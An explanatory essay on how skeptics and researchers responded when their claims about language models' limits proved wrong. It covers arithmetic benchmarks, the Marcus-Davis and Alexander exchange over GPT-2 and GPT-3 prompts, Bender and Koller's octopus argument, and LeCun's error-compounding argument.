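# How skeptics and worried researchers have responded when their claims about AI proved wrong

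## What does it mean to say that AI cannot do something, and what would show it false?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools such as a calculator. Since 2019 many people have said with confidence that language models could not do some task, or would soon cause some serious harm, and events have contradicted many of these claims. The people who made them include academic critics of AI, researchers who fear its dangers, and companies that build it. Some later said they had been wrong, while others restated the claim or asked for a harder test. We can judge these replies only if we know what the original claim ruled out, which is often hard to establish.

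Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use them to compare AI systems. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks, but it may not show a broader ability, such as reasoning. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes growing disagreement over this question as models quickly reach the top of the standard benchmarks.

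Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, reports that the model and its training data were each about a hundred times larger than those of its predecessor, GPT-2. People trying to tell GPT-3's 500-word news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, close to chance, and did better with articles from smaller models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, noted that researchers had mostly managed to forecast how well a larger model would predict text, but had been less successful at forecasting which skills it would have.

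### Three meanings of "cannot"

A claim that AI cannot do something may mean only that a particular model fails at it today. Such an observation stays true of that model but may be weak evidence about the next one. Bowman collected cases in which researchers overlooked this. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small, automatically generated additions to a text could fool the reading-comprehension systems of the time. Later papers cited the result as a fact about current systems, although models from 2019 had already halved the error rates. Bowman also examined ten papers on language models' weaknesses from a 2021 conference and found that the typical one studied a model almost three years old. BERT, a frequent subject of such studies, scored slightly below chance on a test of common sense on which a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96%.

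"Cannot" can also mean that a whole kind of system is unable in principle to do something, however large or well trained it is. No number of failures proves such a claim, but one success by a system of that kind refutes it. Whether a success counts therefore depends on which systems the speaker meant to include, for instance whether they meant to include a language model that can run computer code.

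A third meaning is that AI succeeds at the task without any real understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning", but points out that no prediction follows from it about tasks that take place wholly in language. A translation program might build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and use it for every sentence. Under such a definition it would still be working without meaning, so no translation score could count against the claim.

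Other denials of understanding can be tested. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare a network that has memorized a large table of sums with one that has learned a general method of adding. They call only the second competent, even if its method is unlike a human's. So a critic who says that a model "doesn't really understand addition", meaning that it has memorized a table, is predicting that it will fail on sums that aren't in the table.

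Arguments go wrong when a speaker switches between meanings of "cannot". A failure today does not show that AI will never succeed. If someone predicts that AI will fail at a task and responds to its success with "but it doesn't understand", they are defending a different claim, unless they said beforehand that they meant understanding.

### The four parts of a testable claim

A claim about what AI can or cannot do becomes testable once it specifies the task, the system, the standard of success and the date. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) formally defines a capability in a way that covers most of these. A model has a capability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompt wordings, is clearly above a threshold and stays there when the wording changes slightly. In symbols, E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, where M is the model, q a question, p a prompt, m the score and τ the threshold. The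 formula has no date because M is one fixed model, but a claim about "AI" in general needs one.

The system includes its settings, its tools and any human help. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from "none" to "low" lifted its accuracy on a set of logic puzzles by 20.6 percentage points. The claim "GPT-5.4 cannot solve these" could therefore be fair at "none" and false at "low". Likewise, if a mathematician picks the best of fifty answers, the result belongs to the mathematician and the model together.

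Whether a model can do a task depends just as much on what counts as a correct answer. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models without tools, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The models scored between 25% and 61%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, so a grader who accepted anything within 5% would have marked most of them correct. The result also depends on the size of the numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models got more than half of multiplications right up to eight digits, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four, and every model failed at fifteen.

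### One example: "language models cannot do arithmetic"

This sentence has been in circulation for years. It covers at least six claims, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, without tools, cannot reliably add four-digit numbers | A high score by GPT-3 itself on such sums |
| The leading models of 2025 cannot reliably add 100-digit numbers when the user wants only the answer | A near-perfect score by one of those models under that instruction |
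| Language models cannot add long numbers reliably even when they can run code | A near-perfect score by one model that runs code |
| Making models larger, with no change in how they learn, will not teach them long multiplication | A larger model, trained the same way, that multiplies correctly |
| Networks of this type cannot learn long multiplication under any training | One such network that does it, however its makers trained it |
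| Language models recall answers and do not calculate | Right answers to sums too numerous to memorize, or a general method found inside the network |

The claim about GPT-3 is true. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that, with a few solved examples in the prompt, the model correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 80.4% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions. Because these figures describe only GPT-3, later models can't make the claim false, and the figures are a poor guide to what those models can do.

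The best evidence on the models of 2025 comes from *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026). They wrote 100 random additions for every length from 1 to 100 digits, told each model to write just the answer, and required an exact match. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models tested were already making a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The claim therefore holds for those models when they are told to write just the answer. With permission to run code, the same Gemini model did far better, because it usually worked out the sum with a short program. It still made occasional errors when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the result. So the claim about code is false if "reliably" means nearly always, but holds if it means never making a mistake.

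*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tests whether size or training is to blame when transformers, the network design behind today's language models, fail at multiplication. The researchers trained a tiny transformer on products of two four-digit numbers. With the standard method, which shows the network only questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a larger version did no better. They then trained the small design on examples that at first spelled out the intermediate steps, and removed a few more steps at each pass until only question and answer remained. This time it got 100% right. That refutes the claim that transformers cannot learn long multiplication under any training. The claim about size is weakened but not refuted, because the paper also cites a model of two billion parameters that leveled off at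 95% under ordinary training, and whether 95% counts as having learned to multiply depends, again, on the standard.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a purpose-built neural model with 321 parameters that multiplies without error, even on numbers hundreds of times longer than those it trained on. This result refutes the claim that neural networks cannot multiply, but it doesn't affect claims about language models, because the model isn't one.

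A model could memorize the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. No training set could hold every pair of 100-digit numbers, so even partial success on those is evidence against pure recall. The errors are also evidence against it. Bie and colleagues traced 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes to a botched carry or misaligned numbers, which looks more like careless long addition than gaps in a memorized table. When Bai and colleagues examined their successful network, they found that it stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them later, as a person does on paper. But that network was small and trained only for this task, so it would be risky to assume that a commercial model works the same way.

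### Claims about danger

A danger claim says that AI will cause a stated harm by a given date or under a given condition. It has the same parts as a claim that AI cannot do something. "AI will wreck elections" specifies none of them. "By the end of 2027, a language model open to the public will help someone with no training to cut off power to 100,000 homes" specifies the harm, its size, the system and the date, so people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it had happened.

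Careful people state claims about AI's dangers as probabilities more often than they do claims about its abilities, and a single outcome does not refute a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a harm a 90% chance of happening by 2027, another gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. The first forecaster had allowed a 10% chance for what occurred and the second 70%, so the outcome favors the second by seven to one. That is evidence, but someone who says 90% on ten occasions should expect to be wrong about once. An outcome disconfirms a claim if the claim, as worded, ruled that outcome out or called it very unlikely. Testing a milder claim requires a whole record of forecasts.

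A warning may also prevent what it warns of. If a researcher says that a chatbot will give out recipes for poison unless its maker adds filters, and the maker adds them, then nobody has tested the prediction. An unconditional warning is harder to judge when its author says only afterwards that the harm didn't happen because people listened. That explanation may be right, but it needs evidence of who acted on the warning, what they changed, and what happened where nobody did.

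Publishing a claim that AI cannot do something can also help make the claim false, because it shows developers what to fix. Bie and colleagues expect that tools or special training could probably fix the weakness they report, but would do little about weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Partly for this reason, it helps to know exactly what failed. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best models of its time, and whether the testers designed the test to trick it.

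### Revising, reframing and moving the goalposts

Suppose a critic writes in 2024 that no language model will compose a crossword fit for a newspaper before 2030. In 2026 a newspaper prints one that a language model composed.

If she replies, "I was wrong. I thought these models couldn't plan a whole grid, and I now think they can", that is revision, because she admits the claim was wrong and changes the belief behind it. If she replies that the crossword was only an illustration and her real point was that models have no wit, that is reframing. She keeps the general thesis and treats the failed claim as an example of it, or as something readers misunderstood. If she says, "Wake me when one wins a prize for cryptic crosswords", she is moving the goalposts. She replaces a test a model passed with a harder one, without granting that the model passed or that passing counts as evidence.

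The same labels apply to a researcher who lets the date of a predicted disaster pass and names a later one without comment, and to a company that misses a promised breakthrough and promises a bigger one. None of these labels shows whether the thesis behind the claim is true. Reframing can be honest, and readers can check by looking at what the person wrote before the outcome was known. A harder test can also be fair, for example if the old one turned out to be about as easy for a system without the ability as for one with it. Setting a harder test is moving the goalposts when the person refuses to give any credit for passing the old one.

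### Why one failed prediction seldom refutes a theory

A respectable philosophical argument, the Duhem-Quine thesis, supports reframing. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments or about what else is acting on the thing under study. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all beliefs, holding that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others.

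In the encyclopedia's classic example, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers kept the theory but gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Later they explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the oddity.

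A critic who predicts that a language model will fail at a task may reason that models lack some faculty and that the task requires it. If the model succeeds, the critic can decide that the task didn't require the faculty and still hold that models lack it. Similarly, when a model fails, those who credit it with an ability can blame the format of the test, and sometimes they are right. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding ways of testing the same knowledge produced lower scores, especially in smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the result of one test doesn't establish whether a model has a capacity.

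Some excuses are still better than others. Astronomers could check for Neptune and Vulcan with a telescope, and some excuses about AI can be checked too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had received neither. Andrew Lampinen later suspected that this difference explained the result. He added a few examples to the prompt and found that the models did as well as the people or better.

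Critics often explain a model's success by saying it had already seen the answers, and that claim can be tested too. GPT-3's developers looked for overlap between their benchmarks and its training data, and found 132 of the Winograd schemas, a well-known set of pronoun puzzles. The model's score was 2.6% lower on the puzzles that showed no overlap. Memory may have helped a little, but it could not account for most of a score of nearly 90%.

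## What happened to the questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong?

The best-documented dispute about language models' failures began in January 2020 with a short list of prompts and is still going. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, has argued one side with his frequent co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Their main opponent in the early years was the blogger Scott Alexander. Both sides published their prompts and the models' answers, so we can check most of their claims about each other.

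### The first list

Marcus began with GPT-2. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he treated the model as an experiment on the old philosophical question of whether intelligence needs built-in structure. Kant and, much later, the linguist Noam Chomsky held that it does, while John Locke held that intelligence can come almost entirely from experience. GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time, so if it could reason, that would support Locke's view.

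Marcus credited GPT-2 with writing fluent prose and keeping to a topic. It could also complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". But when he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. It also answered that four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies, and that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. It got about one answer in five right on a benchmark that Marcus had presented a month earlier. He concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had failed "so far" and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". In February, Marcus (2020) proposed one such approach in *The Next Decade in AI*, a hybrid system built around explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

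That conclusion doesn't rule out a later model succeeding. "So far" limits it to what had happened by 2020, and advice to consider other approaches isn't a prediction. But Marcus used the wrong answers as evidence, and that evidence is weaker if a larger model of the same design answers the questions correctly.

### The second list

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published a new set of failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the hosts of a dinner party need to move a table that is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 had them saw the door in half.

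Marcus and Davis drew a broader conclusion this time. They wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit" and that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". Because this is a claim about scaling, the performance of later models bears on it, but they did not say how often a model would have to be right to count as trustworthy.

Marcus and Davis also anticipated an objection. GPT-3 got the juice question right when they introduced it as a quiz about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers to choose from. An optimist would say that the model had the knowledge all along and that the original wording had confused it. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't tell beforehand which wording will work.

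The article showed six failures. Marcus and Davis (2020) posted all 157 tests behind the article in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. By their count, GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. Someone who read only the article would probably not have guessed that GPT-3 passed about as often as it failed.

### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 Alexander reran many of the old prompts, word for word, on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new version got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the grader was. It now gave three as the number of trophies and German as the language of the person from Hamburg. It still failed the prompts about where someone's keys were after being left in a pub and how much water stays in a broken bottle.

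One of the two doubtful answers had a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaking fluent Spanish. Alexander defended it, arguing that Americans don't tell each other in English that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about how such a sentence continues. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model wrote "English". His point about what the prompt tested is reasonable, but it relies on the freedom to reword prompts, which Marcus and Davis had objected to.

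Alexander then tried the six failures from the magazine. He counted four answers as right and gave half credit for one about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, for a score of 4.5 out of six.

Alexander saw a repeating cycle in this. A company releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these require true intelligence. A bigger system then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander expected the cycle to continue, and had just bet a reader that image generators would follow it too. But he stressed that this did not prove Marcus wrong. A programmer could fix each flaw that people found in ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence. He claimed only that Marcus's examples could not show that the models lacked something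 essential, because newer models of the same family kept getting them right.

To check whether OpenAI had planted the right answers, Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each original and found no sign that it had. Gary Smith, an economist and critic of AI, had already concluded in March 2022 that OpenAI's contractors were probably writing corrections by hand, after he got sensible answers to questions that GPT-3 had got wrong, including some of Marcus and Davis's. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), the company denied this and Smith said that he had been mistaken. He revised only his explanation for the better answers.

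About 40 of the contractors had also labeled examples that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 further, so the 2022 version differed from the original in more than size. Alexander gave his post the subtitle "AI Size Solves Flubs", but his retest can't separate the effect of size from that of the extra training. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes an earlier test that comes closer to isolating the effect of size. It put Marcus's GPT-2 questions to the original GPT-3, which was much larger than GPT-2 but hadn't been trained on the contractors' examples, and GPT-3 handled them well. The questions followed an introduction saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking would answer "clearly and correctly", so the wording helped again.

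### Could the retest have found a decline?

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He accepted that some of the examples no longer worked and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly. He said he and Davis had tested so little because they lacked access. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had promised them priority access in 2020 but never followed up, so they had depended on favors from people who had it. Any single example was therefore only part of "a pretty good hunch". The complaint about OpenAI is fair, and Alexander also found the refusal baffling. But by June 2022 the lack of access no longer prevented a proper test, because OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to everyone the previous November.

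Davis and Marcus ran that test within days. Their main objection was that Alexander had retried only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they therefore ran 80 of their examples, including those the old model had passed. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, and the failure rate had fallen from 45% to 40%. Some answers had got worse, however. Given the prompt "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join", the model's answer was seven frogs in 2020 but five in 2022.

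The objection is stronger than they made it, because GPT-3's answers vary by chance from one run to the next. If a prompt fails half the time and a critic publishes it because it failed, it will pass half the time on a retest even if nobody has changed the model. Chance probably doesn't explain the results on the GPT-2 list, since a model that passed one such prompt in five would get five or more out of nine only about 2% of the time. It is a serious possibility for the six prompts from the magazine.

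But chance also limits what the full rerun can show. A rise of five percentage points on 80 prompts could easily be luck, so the result is consistent with anything from no improvement to a fairly large one. The grading was strict too, since an answer passed only if it had no errors of content and no serious errors of style. Davis and Marcus themselves noted that the new version was much less likely to give absurd answers and that its mistakes were subtler, but a count of passes doesn't reflect these improvements.

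On the six prompts from the magazine, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests:

| Prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Alexander's grade, 2022 | Davis and Marcus's grade, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Right | Flawed |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Right | Right |
| Lawyer with stained suit pants | Wears a bathing suit to court | Half right | Wrong |
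| A present for Jack, who has a top | Janet insists on buying a top | Wrong | Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right | Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Wanders off to a cremation company | Right | Right |

They had run the prompts separately, so they were sometimes grading different answers. On the grape juice prompt, for example, Davis and Marcus got a warning that the drink wouldn't taste great.

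### Had the goalposts moved?

Marcus's main defense was that the specific examples had never been the point. He and Davis had complained of poor biological, physical and social reasoning, losing track of objects, and non sequiturs, and he asked whether anyone would seriously say that GPT-3 had solved any of these. Nobody could say so in 2022, when GPT-3 still failed or fumbled half of the 80 prompts and new failures were easy to find. Davis asked it when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) presented another batch of failures, which Davis described as "somewhat cherry-picked", though not drastically.

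Marcus went further and said there had been "zero qualitative change", arguing that the models still lacked any internal model of the world. Their wrong answers are weaker evidence for this claim. In his second reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reported that he had asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is only an anecdote, but if wrong answers prove that a language model has no internal model of the world, they should prove the same about the child.

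Alexander also declined a bet from Marcus that, if OpenAI gave Marcus and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find plenty of failures within a day. Alexander expected that too, so the bet would not have tested his disagreement with Marcus. He instead gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. Marcus named no date, but he wrote that language models without added symbolic systems (programs that work with explicit rules and facts) were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, and added, "If that ever changes, I can retire."

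Marcus said the goalposts had not moved since *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. One of its chapters, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, supports his claim as far as the subject matter goes. It retells a scene from a children's novel in which a boy named Almanzo returns a lost wallet to Mr. Thompson. Marcus and Davis wrote that a good reading system should be able to say why Thompson slapped his pocket and who almost lost $1,500. Given a newspaper item about Ella Fitzgerald's 100th birthday, it should be able to say whether she was alive in 1860. They thought no existing AI could "reliably handle" such questions, but they did not think it impossible to build one that could.

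The 2020 prompts call for the same sort of inference. The wallet story appears four times in the 2022 rerun, and Davis and Marcus passed GPT-3 on three of them. But the chapter gives no score at which a system would count as reliable. Marcus's critics could therefore truthfully say that he hadn't told them what would meet his standard, even though he could truthfully say that he hadn't changed it.

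Marcus's reply was a reframing, and mostly an honest one, because he and Davis had complained in 2020, before anyone knew how later models would do, that GPT-3 was unpredictable in what it got right or wrong. He also granted that the model had passed and that the odds of a right answer had improved, so he wasn't moving the goalposts. But he didn't say what sort of improvement he would count as qualitative.

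Alexander also changed his claim, though by less. In his first post he wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two", although his own retest had just produced wrong answers about the keys, the bottle and Jack's top. In the second post he said this of "most" of them, without noting the change.

### GPT-4 passes all fifteen

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of Alexander's readers gave it the nine GPT-2 prompts and the six GPT-3 prompts from his post and told it to keep its answers short. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 got all fifteen right, including the questions about the keys, the bottle and the top.

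Commenters on the post quickly suggested that GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training. One replied that the web mostly held GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying it would not obviously help, but Alexander's own post had printed correct answers to most of the questions. A commenter tested this more directly by rewording a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. This is evidence against pure recall, though two prompts are a very small test. Others found that GPT-4 still made mistakes when identifying the third word in a sentence, which some blamed on the way these models read text in chunks of several letters.

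In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker considered in 2022 whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis found in the one before. He wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and added that success would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. His doubt was misplaced for these fifteen prompts. He can't be accused of changing his standard afterward, since he said in advance what he would and wouldn't infer, but his position also meant that no result on these prompts could have changed his mind about general intelligence.

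Marcus responded to GPT-4 by criticizing its secrecy. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, design or training data, so "we don't know what explains its success", he wrote, and nobody could predict its failures. This complaint is sound. It also means that outsiders could not confirm the assumption behind his offer of a bet, that GPT-4 would have basically the same design as GPT-3 with more data. Marcus was now more convinced that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" from the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person. But not knowing why a model succeeded is a reason to be less sure about what its successors will fail at.

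Davis meanwhile moved on to problems much harder than the one about frogs on a log. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests on mathematics and science problems of GPT-4 with calculation tools in 2023 and of the reasoning model o1-preview in 2024. Choosing harder questions once a model can answer the easy ones is ordinary testing, and Davis had reported GPT-3's improvements as well as its failures.

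### Todd's complaint

In February 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI would arrive sooner than he had thought. In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, Marcus responded by asking the free version of ChatGPT for a table of the US states with their populations and incomes. The table left out more than half the states. After he complained, ChatGPT produced a longer list without Alaska. It also miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, at one point treating "h" as a vowel. Marcus concluded that ChatGPT was still "pretty much the same mix of brilliance and stupidity" that he had described more than two years earlier.

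Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objected that Marcus was now criticizing limits that AI had already overcome. The free version ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that was not trained to reason at length. Todd gave the same request to o1, a model trained to do so, which he paid $20 a month to use. It listed all 50 states, added population densities that looked right to him, and counted vowels without trouble. He acknowledged that the data probably still contained some mistakes.

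His check was quick. He ran the vowel question on US states instead of Canadian provinces and did not report repeated trials. He also made a small error in describing all fifteen prompts that GPT-4 passed as GPT-3 failures, when nine came from the GPT-2 list. But he was right on the main point. Marcus's test was poor evidence against Son's forecast or claims of rapid progress, because those depend on the best models available, and Marcus had said openly that he was using the unpaid version. The test was fair evidence about what most people got from ChatGPT that week.

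This post comes closer to moving the goalposts than anything else in the exchange. Marcus replaced old questions with new ones and wrote as though little had changed, even though GPT-4 had answered the old ones correctly two years before. It isn't a textbook case, however, because listing the states is no harder for a person than working out where the dry cleaning is.

### The complaint that lasted

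Later in February, in an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus discussed the kind of model that Todd had used. "Hallucinations still plague even the newest systems", he wrote, meaning that they still state falsehoods as fact, and he cited examples that he and the mathematician Daniel Litt had obtained from reasoning models. This was a better reply to Todd than another free-tier transcript would have been. That August, after the release of GPT-5, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine* described users getting badly labeled maps of the states and wrong counts of the letter "b" in "blueberry". At least in some settings, newer models could still fail at tasks similar to those o1 had passed for Todd.

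Marcus continued to criticize the models as unreliable, but his criticism became milder. In 2020 Marcus and Davis quoted Marcus's verdict that what such networks learn is "never reliable". By September 2025 he wrote that GPT-5 still hallucinated "though at a lower rate", in an essay quoted by Simanaitis (2025). In November 2026 he conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that "There is an argument that things are improving", but said that the improvement might not come fast enough to justify the trillions that investors were spending. Nine days later he called a mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help "truly, genuinely amazing", but denied that it meant AGI had arrived.

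Marcus had warned in August 2023 that generative AI might fail commercially, so he did not invent the financial argument after the prompts stopped working. That argument is easier to test than "trustworthy intelligence", because companies eventually have to report whether they make money, but it is a different claim. Marcus cites studies in which companies saw little return on AI as support for his warnings about reliability, yet a company can fail to profit from a tool that works, for instance because its staff don't use it or competition drives down the price.

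## What happened to arguments that language models are limited in principle?

Lists of wrong answers, like those Marcus and Davis published, show only what particular models get wrong. Some critics went further and argued that no language model, however large, could escape certain limits, because of how such models learn or write. The best-known arguments of this kind come from two linguists who argued that text alone can't teach meaning, from a pioneer of neural networks who argued that errors pile up in long answers, and from Noam Chomsky. All of them attached predictions to a general thesis. Several of those predictions have failed, but the theses still have defenders.

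### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain forms but not intentions, and they argue that no learner can work out a relation from data that show only one side of it. If they are right, training on more text of the same kind won't teach a model meaning.

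Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. They say the octopus fails here because it can't connect the words to sticks or bears.

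*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, describes "outright confusion" about the paper's claim. One reason may be that the paper combines its thesis with tests of quite different kinds. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which in one reply suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced eight, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Two other tests were thought experiments. In one, a model trained only on the text of Java programs would have to run a program. In the other, a model that had seen English text and photographs, but nothing linking them, would have to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller called these two tests ridiculous, because the training data leave out what the model would need.

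The prediction about arithmetic was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers although it was trained only to predict text.

The bear example is harder to judge. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and coconut catapults, and many can count the dogs in a photograph. But their developers also train them on captioned pictures, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller had exempted such systems in advance. They wrote that a model could learn meaning to the extent that its extra data reflected what speakers intend, and they counted even the automatic tests that programmers include with their code as a partial link to the world. Defenders can therefore fairly say that today's chatbots fall outside the thesis. But this means that the thesis, which is about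 models trained purely on text, now applies to little of the AI that most people use.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about harms, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices they pick up from the web. Its title became the popular summary of the earlier argument, that a language model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The Weights & Biases interview *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics* treats the harms and the octopus argument as separate topics. The harms don't depend on whether models understand language, since a model that did could still waste electricity.

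Critics and admirers of the phrase often disagree about what it rules out. Correct sums too numerous to memorize are evidence against it if it means that models can only repeat and recombine stretches of text they have seen, but not if it means that nothing connects a model's words to the world. Bender still holds her view, and in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

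### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun helped invent modern neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his argument in 2023. He objects to one feature of language models, which is that they are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

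P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability about 0.00004. LeCun granted that training can reduce e but said that it can't remove the problem, and that fixing it would require models that don't generate text one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his conclusion about language models: "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

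The slides also contain the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself along the way. LeCun was open about the premise but stated his conclusion much less cautiously. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over whether errors really are independent and impossible to recover from.

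Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of getting through n tokens without one is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eₖ is the chance of an error at token k if there has been none before it. If all these chances are equal, the product shrinks toward zero, as LeCun said. But much of an answer may be routine once the hard decisions are made. If ten tokens each have a 5% chance of error and the rest have none, the answer will be correct about 60% of the time, whether it is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

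The argument depends even more on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose that a checker looks at each stretch of 100 tokens, and the model rewrites the stretch until it is correct. With e = 0.01, a stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the model writes about 2,700 tokens to get 1,000 correct ones. Without checks along the way, it would need about 23,000 complete attempts to produce one correct answer of that length. A computer program can do the checking if the task is to write code or a formal proof. A model can also reread its own draft and correct errors, although it may miss some.

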